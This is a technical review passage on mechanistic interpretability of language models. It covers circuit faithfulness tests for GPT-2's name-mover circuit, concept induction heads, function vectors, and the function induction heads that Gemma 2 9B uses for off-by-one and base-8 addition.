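If a model has two parallel routes to the answer and a researcher finds only one, the resulting circuit still passes the faithfulness test. Removing that route exposes the omission, because the model still answers correctly by the other route while nothing remains of the circuit. Wang and colleagues could test only a sample of the about 67 million subsets of the circuit's 26 heads. The gaps between the model's and the circuit's scores were small when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads. But a search for bad cases found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's entire score. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not interpret them.

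Minimality requires every head $v$ to make a difference, at least after some other set $K$ has gone:

$$\lvert F(C\setminus (K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)\rvert$$

Every head changed the score by at least 1% of the model's normal logit difference. The test is lenient because the researchers could choose a favourable $K$ for each head.

The 87% figure is weak evidence that the account is right. A simpler circuit without negative or backup heads came within 0.1 of the model's score, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, even though the simpler one was easier to prove incomplete. The figure also depends on the method. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) removed individual connections instead of whole heads, which fits the proposed circuit better. The median score was then well above 100%, meaning that the circuit separated the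 two names more strongly than the full model does. Even with the original type of ablation, scores varied widely between sentences and were higher for those that begin with "John and Mary" than for those that begin with "Mary and John".

Gong and colleagues tested the circuit's completeness after removing the name movers. The gap between circuit and model was 0.47 without the backups and 0.30 for the full published circuit. It was 0.24 when they replaced the published backups with the eight heads whose importance grew most after the removal. The published backups therefore make the circuit more complete, but less so than these eight heads do.

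Researchers still treat the list as the correct answer when they test automated search methods. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, compares the output of six such methods with the list. Miller and colleagues warn that these comparisons can mislead if the search uses a different kind of ablation from the one used to produce the list.

### A different route for each word order

The original account describes one circuit for all the sentences. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced each prompt separately and found that the prompts form two clear groups in GPT-2 small, depending on which name comes first. Many of the signals between heads are the same in both groups, but those received by one of the main name movers are very different.

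If John comes first, as in "John and Mary went", four heads mark "Mary" as the second item in a pair. An S-inhibition head writes a matching signal at "to", which leads the name mover to attend to "Mary". If Mary comes first, she can't be the second item, so the name mover relies on more general cues about sentence structure.

This changes part of the explanation by Wang and colleagues, who assumed that the name movers' keys at "Mary" contain little information about the task, so that the model finds her mainly by avoiding John. In one of the two word orders, the model also seems to identify her directly. The descriptions of the signals are tentative, because a language model wrote them and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small passed a test of whether their descriptions were meaningful. The division into two groups doesn't depend on the descriptions, and it fits the earlier finding that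 the position signal depends on "and", since in both cases the model uses a name's place in the pair.

### How well the case shows containment

The recipient-naming circuit is the clearest example of one known circuit working inside another, though it comes from a 2019 model with 124 million parameters and from sentences that follow a few templates. Its heads and the connection between them match those of ordinary induction. On repeated random tokens, two of its four induction heads are among the model's five strongest induction heads. The other two have less distinct attention patterns. The circuit's two previous-token heads are the strongest in the model, and path patching shows that they act on the induction heads' keys.

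Removing heads from the isolated circuit also lowered its logit difference, as expected. It fell from 2.62 to 0.97 without the four induction heads, to 1.31 without the two previous-token heads, and to 0.60 without the duplicate-token heads. The circuit therefore needs both ways of detecting the repetition. The starting value of 2.62 is lower than the 3.10 in the faithfulness test, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

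The match is less complete for what the induction heads do. They find an earlier occurrence of the current token in the usual way, but the larger circuit uses their output as a pointer. If they were copying the token that followed that occurrence, they would promote "went". Recognising a familiar component can tell a researcher where to look, but the researcher still has to work out its role in the larger circuit. Wang and colleagues left open how the induction heads produce the pointer. They also did not trace what the MLP layers contribute, although the model preferred "John" when all but the first of those layers were removed.

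## From copying words to carrying a task: concept induction heads and function vectors

A strict induction head can only repeat tokens already in the prompt, but much of what models learn from a prompt requires more than copying. The right answer to "Italy: Rome, Japan: Tokyo, France:" doesn't appear in the prompt, and a French word usually shares no tokens with its English translation. Researchers have found two kinds of attention head that help in such cases. Concept induction heads copy the meaning of a word, and function vector heads carry the task that the examples demonstrate. Both resemble induction heads in some ways, which raises the question of whether they are built from induction heads or develop from them.

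### How far literal copying goes

Literal copying can look like something more sophisticated. Park and colleagues (2025) placed 16 words, such as "apple" and "bird", on a four-by-four grid and gave Llama 3.1 8B a long sequence of words from a random walk over it, in which each word was followed by one of its neighbours. The model never saw the grid but gradually learned to predict valid next words. When they averaged the model's activations for each word and plotted the averages in two dimensions, the words formed a grid. They concluded that the model had reorganised its representations to match the grid, and that this enabled its good predictions.

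Plain induction would give the same predictions without any map, because whatever followed "apple" earlier in the walk is a neighbour of "apple" and therefore a valid continuation. Ablations in the same model support this explanation. Removing the 32 strongest induction heads lowered accuracy much more than removing 32 random heads, yet the plot still showed a grid. The grid-like arrangement is therefore not enough for good predictions.

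Removing the strongest previous-token heads spoiled both the predictions and the grid. These heads may produce the grid as a side effect, because they mix each word's vector with that of the word before it, which is always a neighbour. Sixteen random vectors also form a grid when each is mixed once with those of its neighbours. But previous-token heads are active from the start of the walk, so this doesn't explain why the grid appears only late.

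### Heads that copy whole words

Literal copying can't translate "pommes de terre" into "potatoes", because the two consist of different tokens and different numbers of them. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that copy a word as a unit. They studied four open models with about seven or eight billion parameters each: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B.

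Their method uses words that the model splits into several tokens, such as "waxwing", which becomes "w", "ax" and "wing". The prompt contains random tokens, then "waxwing", then the same random tokens again, so "waxwing" should come next. The researchers saved one head's output at the end of this prompt and inserted it into a prompt with a different first half. A head that copies single tokens should make "w" more likely. A head that carries the whole word should also make "ax" more likely one position later. To find concept induction heads, the researchers ranked heads by this second effect, using 1,024 names and phrases. To find token induction heads, they replaced the word with random tokens and measured the first effect.

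Few heads ranked highly on both lists, and the two kinds attend to different tokens. When Llama 2 7B is about to copy "windowpane", which it splits into the tokens "window", "p" and "ane", token heads attend to "window" and concept heads attend to "ane". Earlier research had found that models tend to store the meaning of a multi-token word at its last token.

Single heads have tiny effects. The strongest concept head in Llama 2 7B raises the probability of the later token by about 0.1 percentage points, roughly ten times as much as the next head. Removing many heads at once gives better evidence for two separate routes.

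### Removing one route or the other

For this test, Feucht and colleagues gave the models a numbered list of ten words, then a second list of their translations, synonyms, antonyms or exact copies, and the model had to supply the last item. In Llama 2 7B, removing concept heads damaged performance on translations, synonyms and antonyms but not on exact copying. Removing token heads destroyed the model's ability to copy nonsense strings but left the tasks that depend on meaning largely intact. The model could still copy English words after either removal, as expected if either route can copy them.

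The other models separated the routes less cleanly. In OLMo 2 7B, removing concept heads also damaged nonsense copying. In Pythia 6.9B, removing token heads also damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues suggest that Pythia's two routes may still be partly fused because it was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, while the other models were trained on at least two trillion.

Without its token heads, a model can start to paraphrase. When the researchers removed 32 of them from Llama 2 7B and asked it to repeat a sentence, it changed "in many cases have caught myself" to "I have caught myself many times". Llama 3 8B, asked to repeat a Python loop, wrote an equivalent one-line expression. The researchers compare this to deep dyslexia, a reading disorder in which patients grasp a word's meaning but lose its exact form, as when one patient read "canary" as "parrot".

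Concept heads seem to carry meaning independently of language. In one experiment, researchers took the outputs of the 80 strongest concept heads, out of 1,024 heads, while Llama 2 7B was translating the Spanish "niño" (child) into Italian. They then inserted these outputs while the model was translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model answered with the Chinese word for "child".

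Inserting the outputs of function vector heads from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one instead made the model translate the German word into English. In this setting, concept heads determine which word the model translates, and function vector heads determine the target language. In both Llama models, however, the strongest concept head is also the strongest function vector head, so the two groups are not entirely separate.

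### A vector that carries the task

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, introduced function vectors and a procedure for extracting them.

1. Give the model many prompts that demonstrate one task, such as "Italy: Rome, Japan: Tokyo, France:". For each attention head, average its output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples so that they no longer show the task. Run the model on these prompts, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much more likely the right answer becomes.
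3. Repeat this for every head and many tasks, and keep the heads with the largest average effect. In GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, the researchers kept 10 of 448 heads.
4. For the task $t$, add up the average outputs $\bar a^{\,t}$ of this set of heads $\mathcal{A}$. The sum is the function vector:

$$v_t=\sum_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\bar a^{\,t}$$

5. Add $v_t$ to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers.

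The new prompt can be a single question without examples. With the capitals vector added, a model given only "France" tends to answer "Paris". The table shows average accuracy on six tasks: antonyms, capital letters, capital cities, translation into French, past tenses and plurals. It includes only questions that the model gets right when given ten proper examples.

| Model | No examples | No examples, with vector | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, with vector |
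|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The vectors also work in ordinary sentences. Given the prompt "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", with a real word in place of x, GPT-J gave the word's opposite 0.3% of the time. Adding the antonym vector raised this to 68%.

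The same vector works for any country, so it does not contain the answer. It also has little effect when added in late layers. Todd and colleagues take this to mean that the vector triggers a computation in later layers that finds the capital.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, found something very similar at the same time. They used the whole residual stream at one position instead of the outputs of selected heads. They computed the vector with a dummy question to keep the real one out of it. For example, they ran the model on "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →", saved the residual stream at the last arrow in a middle layer, and substituted it at the arrow in "Corn →". Across 18 tasks and seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, this preserved about 80–90% of the models' accuracy with examples. Without the examples or the vector, the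 models reached only 10–20%.

The vector can override the examples in the prompt. Hendel and colleagues gave a model examples of finding the next letter of the alphabet, but inserted the vector for capitalising a letter. The model capitalised the letter in 77% of cases.

Function vectors can also be combined by arithmetic. Todd and colleagues tested this on lists of countries by taking the vector for giving the first country's capital, subtracting the vector for copying the first country, and adding the vector for copying the last. In GPT-J, the combined vector produced the last country's capital 60% of the time, compared with 32% for a prompt with ten examples. The same arithmetic failed for translating the last word into French, where the combined vector scored 6% and the prompt scored 45%. Some tasks therefore seem to divide into selecting an item and transforming it, and the model can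 recombine the two parts. This is evidence that task representations compose, but it doesn't show whether the circuits that produce them contain smaller circuits.

### How examples combine into the vector

Neither of the 2023 papers explained how a model constructs the vector from its examples. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectured that it is a weighted sum of contributions from the individual examples. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, found that this is close to the truth, mainly in Gemma 2 2B. They blocked the last token's attention to all examples but one, recorded the resulting function vector $v_i$, and repeated this for each example. They then fitted

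$$v\approx\sum_i w_i v_i$$

with a fixed weight $w_i$ for each place in the prompt. The sum accounted for at least 87.5% of the variation in the full vector on average, and adding it to prompts without examples reproduced most of the full vector's effect.

In ordinary prompts, function vector heads mostly favour recent examples. Their attention becomes more selective when some examples are ambiguous. For instance, "put: put" could show either copying a verb or giving its past tense. In one test with ten examples, the three unambiguous ones received 32% of the attention when the examples could not exchange information and 61% when they could. In most of the ambiguous tasks, the heads' preference among the examples depended largely on the examples and less on the question, though the question mattered more for capitalisation.

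Other heads then have to turn the vector into an answer. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, studied this in Gemma 2 2B with two rules for arbitrary words, repeat the first word (ABA) or the second (ABB). The study builds on the circuit that Yang, Campbell and colleagues described, in which symbolic induction heads work on variables instead of tokens and retrieval heads then fetch the actual word.

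Given two words and no examples, the model followed the ABA rule 1% of the time. Adding a function vector raised this to 86%. With the vector in place, removing nine retrieval heads lowered the figure to 13%, while removing seven symbolic induction heads lowered it only to 65%. For ABB, removing the symbolic induction heads made no difference. The vector can thus largely replace what the symbolic induction heads supply, but it is of little use without the retrieval heads. Showing this took a strong intervention, in which Wessel multiplied the vector by 25, but random vectors of the same size did not help.

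Yang and colleagues also found that heads that contribute more to symbolic induction tend to contribute more to carrying function vectors, with a correlation of 0.82. Some function vector heads may therefore perform this kind of induction. The two levels would then resemble each other, since the same operation would recur in different heads. This overlap need not hold for every rule that a model infers from examples, because the function induction heads that infer "add one" do not overlap with function vector heads.

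### From induction head to function vector head

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function vector heads directly. They tested 12 models with 70 million to seven billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B. In each model, they selected the 2% of heads that, in repeated random text, attended most strongly to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence. They also selected the 2% that scored highest on Todd and colleagues' test.

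In seven of the models, no head belonged to both groups. In the other five, the overlap was 5–15%. The groups are still related, since function vector heads typically rank around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads rank about as high for carrying function vectors.

Yin and Steinhardt compared the importance of the two groups by removing each and measuring few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks, meaning accuracy on a new case after a few examples (ten in their tests). Removing function vector heads lowered accuracy more than removing induction heads did, especially in larger models. The damage from removing induction heads came mainly from heads that did both jobs. When the top function vector heads were spared, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters was about as harmful as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads while sparing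 the top induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially. In the smallest model, the two groups mattered about equally.

This seems to contradict Olsson and colleagues, who linked induction heads to in-context learning in general and regarded repeating arbitrary sequences as a simple form of few-shot learning. However, they measured how much a model's predictions improve over the course of a text, not its few-shot accuracy. When Yin and Steinhardt used the same measure as Olsson and colleagues, they found that induction heads matter more than function vector heads in all but the smaller models, although the difference shrank as models grew.

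The ablations are evidence against containment in the larger models, because removing induction heads should have disabled function vector heads if they needed the induction heads' output. However, backup heads may have taken over. The test for induction heads also used random tokens, so it would mainly find heads that copy literally, and concept induction heads may have been left in place. Feucht and colleagues suggest that token induction heads matter little for few-shot tasks because these tasks seldom require verbatim copying.

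Yin and Steinhardt traced how these heads develop using eight training snapshots of each Pythia model. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000. Function vector heads appeared at around step 16,000 and strengthened gradually until the end of training. Many strong function vector heads had first behaved like induction heads, with induction scores as high as those of heads that remained induction heads. Their induction scores then fell as their function vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the opposite direction.

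The researchers consider two explanations. Learning induction first may make the more effective mechanism easier to learn. This fits the one-way change, but some function vector heads never had high induction scores. Alternatively, function vector heads may combine induction with something else, so their induction scores fall as they take on more jobs. If so, removing heads with little induction should do less harm, but it did considerable harm. The researchers lean towards the first explanation, which they call a conjecture.

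This is the most direct evidence that one level of the hierarchy develops out of another, because it follows individual heads instead of only comparing when two abilities appear. But it is observational, so a head in a suitable layer might learn induction first because induction is easier, and then learn to carry tasks without benefiting from that earlier stage. The evidence for concept induction heads is similar but weaker. Feucht and colleagues found that some of the strongest ones in OLMo 2 7B had begun as token induction heads, but the pattern was less clear in Pythia 6.9B.

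### Training a model to copy more

If induction is a step toward few-shot learning, extra training on copying might improve few-shot learning. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (Sabry and Belz, 2025) tested this by training models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters from scratch. Some were trained only on ordinary text, and others also on short snippets of 20 random tokens followed by the same tokens in the same order, in reverse order, or in a mixture of the two. The chance of inserting a snippet before each text fell from 50% at the start of training to zero by the end. Models of the same size used the same amount of computation.

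At the two smaller sizes, training with the snippets produced slightly more induction heads, and in earlier layers, but few-shot performance hardly changed. On 14 standard benchmarks, the best 0.5-billion-parameter model trained with snippets averaged 23.9, against 23.6 for the plain-text model. The results were also close on 19 tasks from Todd and colleagues' collection. At one billion parameters, the plain-text model was clearly better on these tasks.

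At the largest size, the snippets did not increase induction, so this result is weaker evidence against the stepping-stone idea than it seems. The plain-text model had stronger early induction heads, and 12 of its selected heads showed some copying, compared with six in the model trained on forward copies. The model with more induction was therefore also better at few-shot learning at this size. Sabry and Belz state in their abstract that the snippets reliably increase induction activity, but their measurements support this only for the two smaller sizes.

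They also removed the strongest induction heads in each layer and measured performance on the tasks from Todd and colleagues. Scores fell by 22.6% in the smallest plain-text model but by 4.9% in the smallest model trained on forward copies. At one billion parameters, the drops were 19.5% and 14.5%. The models trained on snippets seem to have relied less on their strongest induction heads, perhaps because they had more redundant ones. But the figures are noisy, since removing random heads from the smallest plain-text model raised its score by 17%.

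The snippets also replaced some ordinary text, and the models trained on them predicted ordinary text less well at every size, which could have hidden a benefit from the extra copying. The experiment shows that practice at literal copying is not enough to improve few-shot learning in small models, but it cannot show whether induction is necessary for function vector heads to form. Yin and Steinhardt suggest testing this more directly by removing induction heads during training and seeing how function vector heads then develop.

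## Off-by-one addition: inferring a function from examples

Research on function vectors mostly uses tasks like naming capitals or giving opposites. A model has seen these tasks many times in training, so the examples in the prompt may only need to indicate which one to do. In off-by-one addition, every answer is one too high, so after "1+1=3" and "2+2=5" the model should complete "3+3=" with 7. Unlike those tasks, this rule has probably never come up in training, and following it means departing from arithmetic the model has learned well.

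Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, traced how open models perform off-by-one addition and described a circuit that infers "add one" from the examples and applies it to a new sum. They called it function induction because its wiring resembles that of ordinary induction. For the proposed hierarchy, it matters whether the circuit contains ordinary induction heads or only has similar wiring.

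### The task and the models

Ye and colleagues tested six models: Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Phi-4 14B. Each model got 100 problems with numbers up to 999 and as many as 32 examples. The right answer never appeared among the examples' answers, so a model could not copy it. All six improved with more examples, and Llama 3 8B and Phi-4 were nearly perfect after eight. Llama 2 was much weaker, scoring 6% on single-digit problems.

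Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B scored higher when the right answer appeared among the examples, so they seem to rely partly on copying when they can.

Ye and colleagues traced the circuit in Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers of 16 heads each, using single-digit problems. They searched for the circuit with four examples per prompt and ran most of the later tests with 16. Gemma solves 33% of the problems with four examples and 86% with 16, so it did not yet follow the rule on most of the prompts used in the search. The search could still work because it measured shifts in the logits, which does not require correct answers.

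### Measuring one head's share

The search used path patching between two prompts, an ordinary one ("1+1=2, 2+2=4, 3+3=") and an altered one ("1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3="). Ye and colleagues inserted one head's output from the ordinary prompt into the altered run along a single path, such as directly to the output logits or into the values of one later head. They measured how far the model's prediction moved from 7 back towards 6.

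Let $F$ be the logit of 6 minus the logit of 7. The relative logit difference is

$$r=\frac{F_{\text{patched}}-F_{\text{altered}}}{F_{\text{altered}}-F_{\text{ordinary}}}$$

The numerator is the change that the patch causes, and the denominator is the full gap between the two prompts. An $r$ of 0 means the patch made no difference, and −100% means the model has fully returned to ordinary addition.

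Here is an example with invented logits. Suppose $F$ is −3 on the altered prompt, +5 on the ordinary one and −0.84 after patching one head. Then

$$r=\frac{-0.84-(-3)}{-3-5}=\frac{2.16}{-8}=-27\%$$

Patching this one head closes about a quarter of the gap. Ye and colleagues report the same value, −27%, for patching the path from H39.7 (head 7 in layer 39) to the output.

### Three groups of heads

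Ten heads changed the output by more than 2%, six in layers 25 to 39 and four in the last two layers. Ye and colleagues then patched the paths into the values of those six heads and found eight more, in layers 29 to 38. They sorted all 18 into three groups and proposed a role for each.

In each example, such as "1+1=3", the eight previous-token heads attend from the answer to the "=" just before it. The model has presumably already predicted 2 at that "=", but the next token is 3. Ye and colleagues propose that these heads record the mismatch at the position of the answer.

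The six function induction heads act at the last "=", where the model predicts the answer. They attend to the answers in the examples, read the information the previous-token heads stored there, and write "add one" into the residual stream.

The four consolidation heads attend mainly to the current token and the start-of-text marker. Ye and colleagues suggest that these heads weigh the ordinary sum, 6, against the off-by-one answer, 7. Together, the heads raise the model's score for the ordinary sum and lower its score for the number one higher. They therefore oppose the function induction heads, much as the negative name-mover heads in GPT-2 small lower the score for the correct name. Ye and colleagues say they understand little about why the consolidation heads exist.

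Logit lens results support the idea that the model adds first and shifts the result later. The logits for the two prompts begin to diverge clearly after layer 25. On the altered prompt, they then move sharply in favour of 7 after layer 38, and two of the function induction heads are in layer 39.

One of the six function induction heads, H25.13, must get its part of the rule in a way the account doesn't explain. It is in layer 25, but the earliest previous-token head is in layer 29, so H25.13 can't read anything from the previous-token heads.

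The table compares the circuit with ordinary induction.

| | Ordinary induction | Function induction |
|---|---|---|
| Example | A B … A, so B | 1+1=3 … 3+3=, so 7 |
| Previous-token head attends | from B to A | from an example's answer to the "=" before it |
| It passes on | which token came before | the mismatch with the expected answer (proposed) |
| Later head attends | from the second A to B | from the last "=" to the examples' answers |
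| Its link to the previous-token head | through its keys | through its values |
| It writes | the token B | part of "add one" |

In ordinary induction, the previous-token head determines where the later head attends, but patching shows that in function induction it affects what the later head copies.

### Removing the heads

To test whether the six function induction heads are necessary, Ye and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with those from the ordinary prompt. With 16 examples, accuracy on off-by-one addition fell from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Setting the six outputs to zero or to an average had the same result, while replacing the outputs of six random heads had little effect. The function induction heads are therefore necessary for the extra step of adding one, but not for ordinary addition.

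Removing the previous-token heads also made the model revert almost completely to ordinary addition. Ye and colleagues found similar groups of heads in Llama 3 8B, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, though Mistral's consolidation heads were weak. Removing the function induction heads made these models revert to ordinary addition too.

The circuit did less well in the test of whether it is enough by itself. The whole model's $F$ averaged 7.17 on ordinary prompts and −1.26 on altered ones. With only the circuit running, $F$ was 0.56 on altered prompts. Measured as a share of the gap, the circuit recovers

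$$\frac{7.17-0.56}{7.17-(-1.26)}=78.4\%$$

of the effect. But 0.56 is positive, so on average the circuit alone still prefers 6. It would have to recover more than 85% to prefer 7. Adding six more heads raised the figure to 89%, which is enough, but two of the six fit none of the three groups.

The circuit also leaves out the MLP layers. Activation patching showed that these layers matter at some positions, and Ye and colleagues suggest that they may help carry out the shift after the heads have written it. The paper leaves this for later work, so it explains how the rule gets from the examples to the final position better than it explains how the model turns 6 into 7.

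### Each head writes a fragment of "add one"

To see what each head contributes, Ye and colleagues used prompts like "2=2, 3=", where the model would normally answer 3. At the last "=", they added the output a head had produced on off-by-one addition prompts and recorded how the logits of the ten digits changed. They repeated this for every digit and for nine heads, the original six and three with weaker effects.

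The heads affect the output differently. H39.7 raises $x+1$, H32.1 raises every digit above $x$, H24.9 lowers $x$ and H28.6 lowers $x-1$. In the slides for their conference talk, Ye, Ren and Jia (2026) also describe a head that raises both $x-1$ and $x+1$. Many of these effects are ambiguous alone, but together they favour $x+1$. For example, if one head raises both neighbours of $x$ and another raises every digit above $x$, $x+1$ is the only digit that both raise. When the researchers summed the outputs of all nine heads, the combined effect was to add one.

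The output of some heads depends on the rule in the examples. H25.13 has its strongest effect when the rule is to add or subtract two. H39.7's output also changes with the rule, while H32.1 and H24.9 lower $x$ regardless of the rule. In ordinary addition, the heads together raise $x$ and lower $x-1$, so they seem to adjust a number by whatever amount the examples show, including zero.

In Llama 2 7B, the combined effect of the heads is closer to adding two than to adding one. This may explain why the model does so badly on the task.

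### Does the circuit contain ordinary induction heads?

On addition prompts, function induction heads behave only partly like induction heads. They attend from "=" to the tokens that followed earlier "=" signs, but they mainly write a shift rather than the answers they attend to. However, a head can behave differently on repeated text than on arithmetic. Neither the paper nor its appendices report testing these heads on repeated random tokens, so the claim that the circuit contains ordinary induction heads is untested.

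The patching experiments could also have missed part of an ordinary induction circuit. In both prompts, an "=" comes before every answer. If a previous-token head marks each answer with "the token before this one was =", the mark is the same in both runs, and swapping that head's activations between runs has no effect. The function induction heads could find the answers through their keys, as ordinary induction heads do, and receive the rule through their values. The experiments would detect only the connection through the values.

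*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) shows attention patterns for heads in layers 2, 8, 15 and 16 of Llama 3 8B. None of these is a function induction head, since Ye and colleagues found all three of the model's function induction heads in layers 23 and 26. This comparison is only partial, because the pictured heads are not a full list of the model's induction heads.

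The existing evidence supports a resemblance to induction heads. In four models, previous-token heads feed later heads that attend back to the answers, with small variations such as a head in Llama 2 7B that attends to the "=" of a different example. The symbolic induction heads that Yang, Campbell and colleagues describe also perform an abstract version of induction. Wessel reports that patching at the symbolic induction stage works even between prompts with no tokens in common, which would be hard to explain if the heads only copied tokens.

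It is also an open question how function induction heads develop during training. Ye and colleagues suggest checking whether they begin as ordinary induction heads, as some function vector heads do. They also tried to produce the mechanism in a three-layer model by training it on equal amounts of ordinary and off-by-one addition. The model got about half of each right, so it had not learned to infer from the examples which rule applied.

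### Function induction heads and function vector heads

Function induction heads and function vector heads both carry a task from the examples to the question. In Llama 2 7B, however, the two groups share no heads. The ten strongest function vector heads are in layers 9 to 16, and the function induction heads are in layers 29 to 31. Ye and colleagues suggest that function induction is a special case of the function vector mechanism, and that late layers use function induction when a task has a second step. In off-by-one addition, the model has to compute the sum before it can add one.

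This explanation is plausible, but the comparison has two weaknesses. Llama 2 performs worst of the models on off-by-one addition, so its function induction heads may be only partly formed. Also, Todd and colleagues identified the ten function vector heads using other tasks, such as antonyms and capitals, and the same procedure might select different heads for off-by-one addition.

### The same heads in other tasks

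Next, Ye and colleagues tested whether Gemma 2 9B uses the six heads for other unusual rules. They chose four tasks, each with an ordinary version and an altered one.

| Task | Ordinary answer | Altered answer |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two to a sum | 4+3=7 | 4+3=9 |
| Multiple choice, moved on by one letter | B | C |
| Caesar cipher, moved on by two letters | c becomes c | c becomes e |
| Addition in base 8 | 25+16=41 | 25+16=43 |

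The multiple-choice questions came from school and university subjects in which Gemma normally scores about 90%. In the altered version, the model has to find the right option and then answer with the next letter.

In all four tasks, removing the six heads made the altered answers much less frequent and the ordinary ones more frequent. This is stronger evidence of reuse than finding similar circuits would be, because the tasks depend on the same heads in the same model. For letters, however, the six heads were only part of the mechanism. Without them, the model still gave the altered answer 12% of the time in multiple choice and 36% of the time in the cipher. When Ye and colleagues also removed the three weaker heads, both figures fell to about zero.

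All four tasks involve moving along an ordered list of numbers or letters, so the tests show that the heads work with different material, but not that they can carry every kind of function. Ye and colleagues make the same point and describe their result as one case of function induction. Gemma managed cipher shifts of one or two letters in either direction, three letters forward and 13 letters, but did badly on the others.

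### Why base-8 addition mostly fails

In base 8, each column can hold only the digits 0 to 7, so eight units become one in the next column. The model could answer correctly by adding in base 10 and then correcting the result. The correction depends on the sum of the unit digits. If the sum is 7 or less, the two systems give the same answer. If it is 8 or 9, both digits of the result must change. If it is 10 or more, only the unit digit changes.

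Ye and colleagues gave Gemma 100 problems of each kind, with 32 examples per prompt, and recorded which digits it changed from the base-10 answer. The correct behaviour is in bold. The published figures in the last row add up to 97.

| Unit digits add up to | Base 10 and base 8 | Neither changed | Units only | Eights only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or less | 60+16 = 76 and 76 | **93** | 6 | 1 | 0 |
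| 8 or 9 | 13+35 = 48 and 50 | 68 | 0 | 16 | **16** |
| 10 or more | 25+16 = 41 and 43 | 83 | **14** | 0 | 0 |

Gemma mostly gave the base-10 answer, even when that answer was wrong. On an equal mix of the three cases, it would score 41%, whereas always giving the base-10 answer would score 33%. When Ye and colleagues removed the function induction heads, Gemma gave the base-10 answer in all 300 problems. The heads therefore produced the few correct adjustments and the seven unnecessary ones in the first row.

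One simple rule covers all three cases. The model has to add two when the unit digits sum to 8 or more, as in the changes from 48 to 50 and from 41 to 43, and otherwise leave the sum unchanged. The function induction heads can supply the shift of two, but another mechanism has to determine when it applies.

Mixed examples may be part of the difficulty. Only 28 of the 64 possible pairs of unit digits require the shift, so most examples are likely to show ordinary addition. If the heads simply combine what the examples show, the signal for adding two will be weak. The three-layer model illustrates this kind of compromise. After training on equal amounts of ordinary addition and adding two to the sum, it added one in 76% of tests with off-by-one examples, though its training had not included that rule.

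Ye and colleagues suggest another explanation: inferring the condition may be an extra step, and Gemma may be unable to infer two steps from examples in a three-step task. Such a limit is plausible because only two layers follow the function induction heads in layer 39, which leaves little room for another operation that needs their result. But the experiment doesn't show whether the model failed to infer the condition or inferred it and couldn't apply it in time. It also tested a 2024 model that had to answer without writing out intermediate steps.

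### Inferring the number to add

Off-by-one addition combines an ordinary sum with a hidden shift. Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied the shift alone in *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces*. After examples such as "5→8" and "1→4", the model has to complete "2→" with 5. It can infer the hidden number $k$ added to each input, here 3, only from the examples. Inputs ranged from 1 to 100 and $k$ from 1 to 30. With five examples, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B got 87% right.

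Hu and colleagues looked for heads whose outputs form a good function vector. Todd and colleagues had scored heads one at a time. Hu and colleagues instead gave each of the 1,024 heads a weight $c_h$ between 0 and 1 and adjusted all the weights together, so that the vector

$$v_k=\sum_h c_h\,\bar a_h^{\,k}$$

made the model add $k$ when it had no examples. Here $\bar a_h^{\,k}$ is the average output of head $h$ on prompts for that $k$. A penalty on the weights pushed most of them to zero.

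This left 33 heads, whose summed outputs gave 85% accuracy. The top 33 heads by Todd and colleagues' method gave only 31%, and the two lists shared 13 heads. Scoring heads one at a time can miss heads that matter for arithmetic, which is another reason for caution about the comparison in Llama 2.

Most of the 33 heads carried no information about $k$ that the vector needed. Hu and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with averages over all values of $k$, which kept general information, such as that the answer should be a number. Leaving just three heads in layers 13 and 15 unchanged was enough to keep accuracy at 79%. Ablating these three while the model read five real examples cut its accuracy from 87% to 43%, while ablating three others of the 33 usually made almost no difference. The remaining 43% suggests that the model can do part of the task without the three heads.

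Each of the three heads represents $k$ mostly in six dimensions. Along suitable directions in this space, the value rises and falls in a repeating wave as $k$ increases. A wave with a period of 10, such as $\cos(2\pi k/10)$, has the same value for 3, 13 and 23, so it depends only on the unit digit. Four directions, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 10, represent the unit digit. The other two, with periods of 25 and 50, represent the rough size of the number. When the researchers removed the four unit-digit directions from a head's output, nearly all of the model's wrong answers had the wrong unit digit.

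The heads take this information mainly from the answers in the examples. When the examples in a prompt use different values of $k$, each answer carries its own difference. For example, the 8 in "5→8" carries 3. The function induction circuit also reads the rule from the answers.

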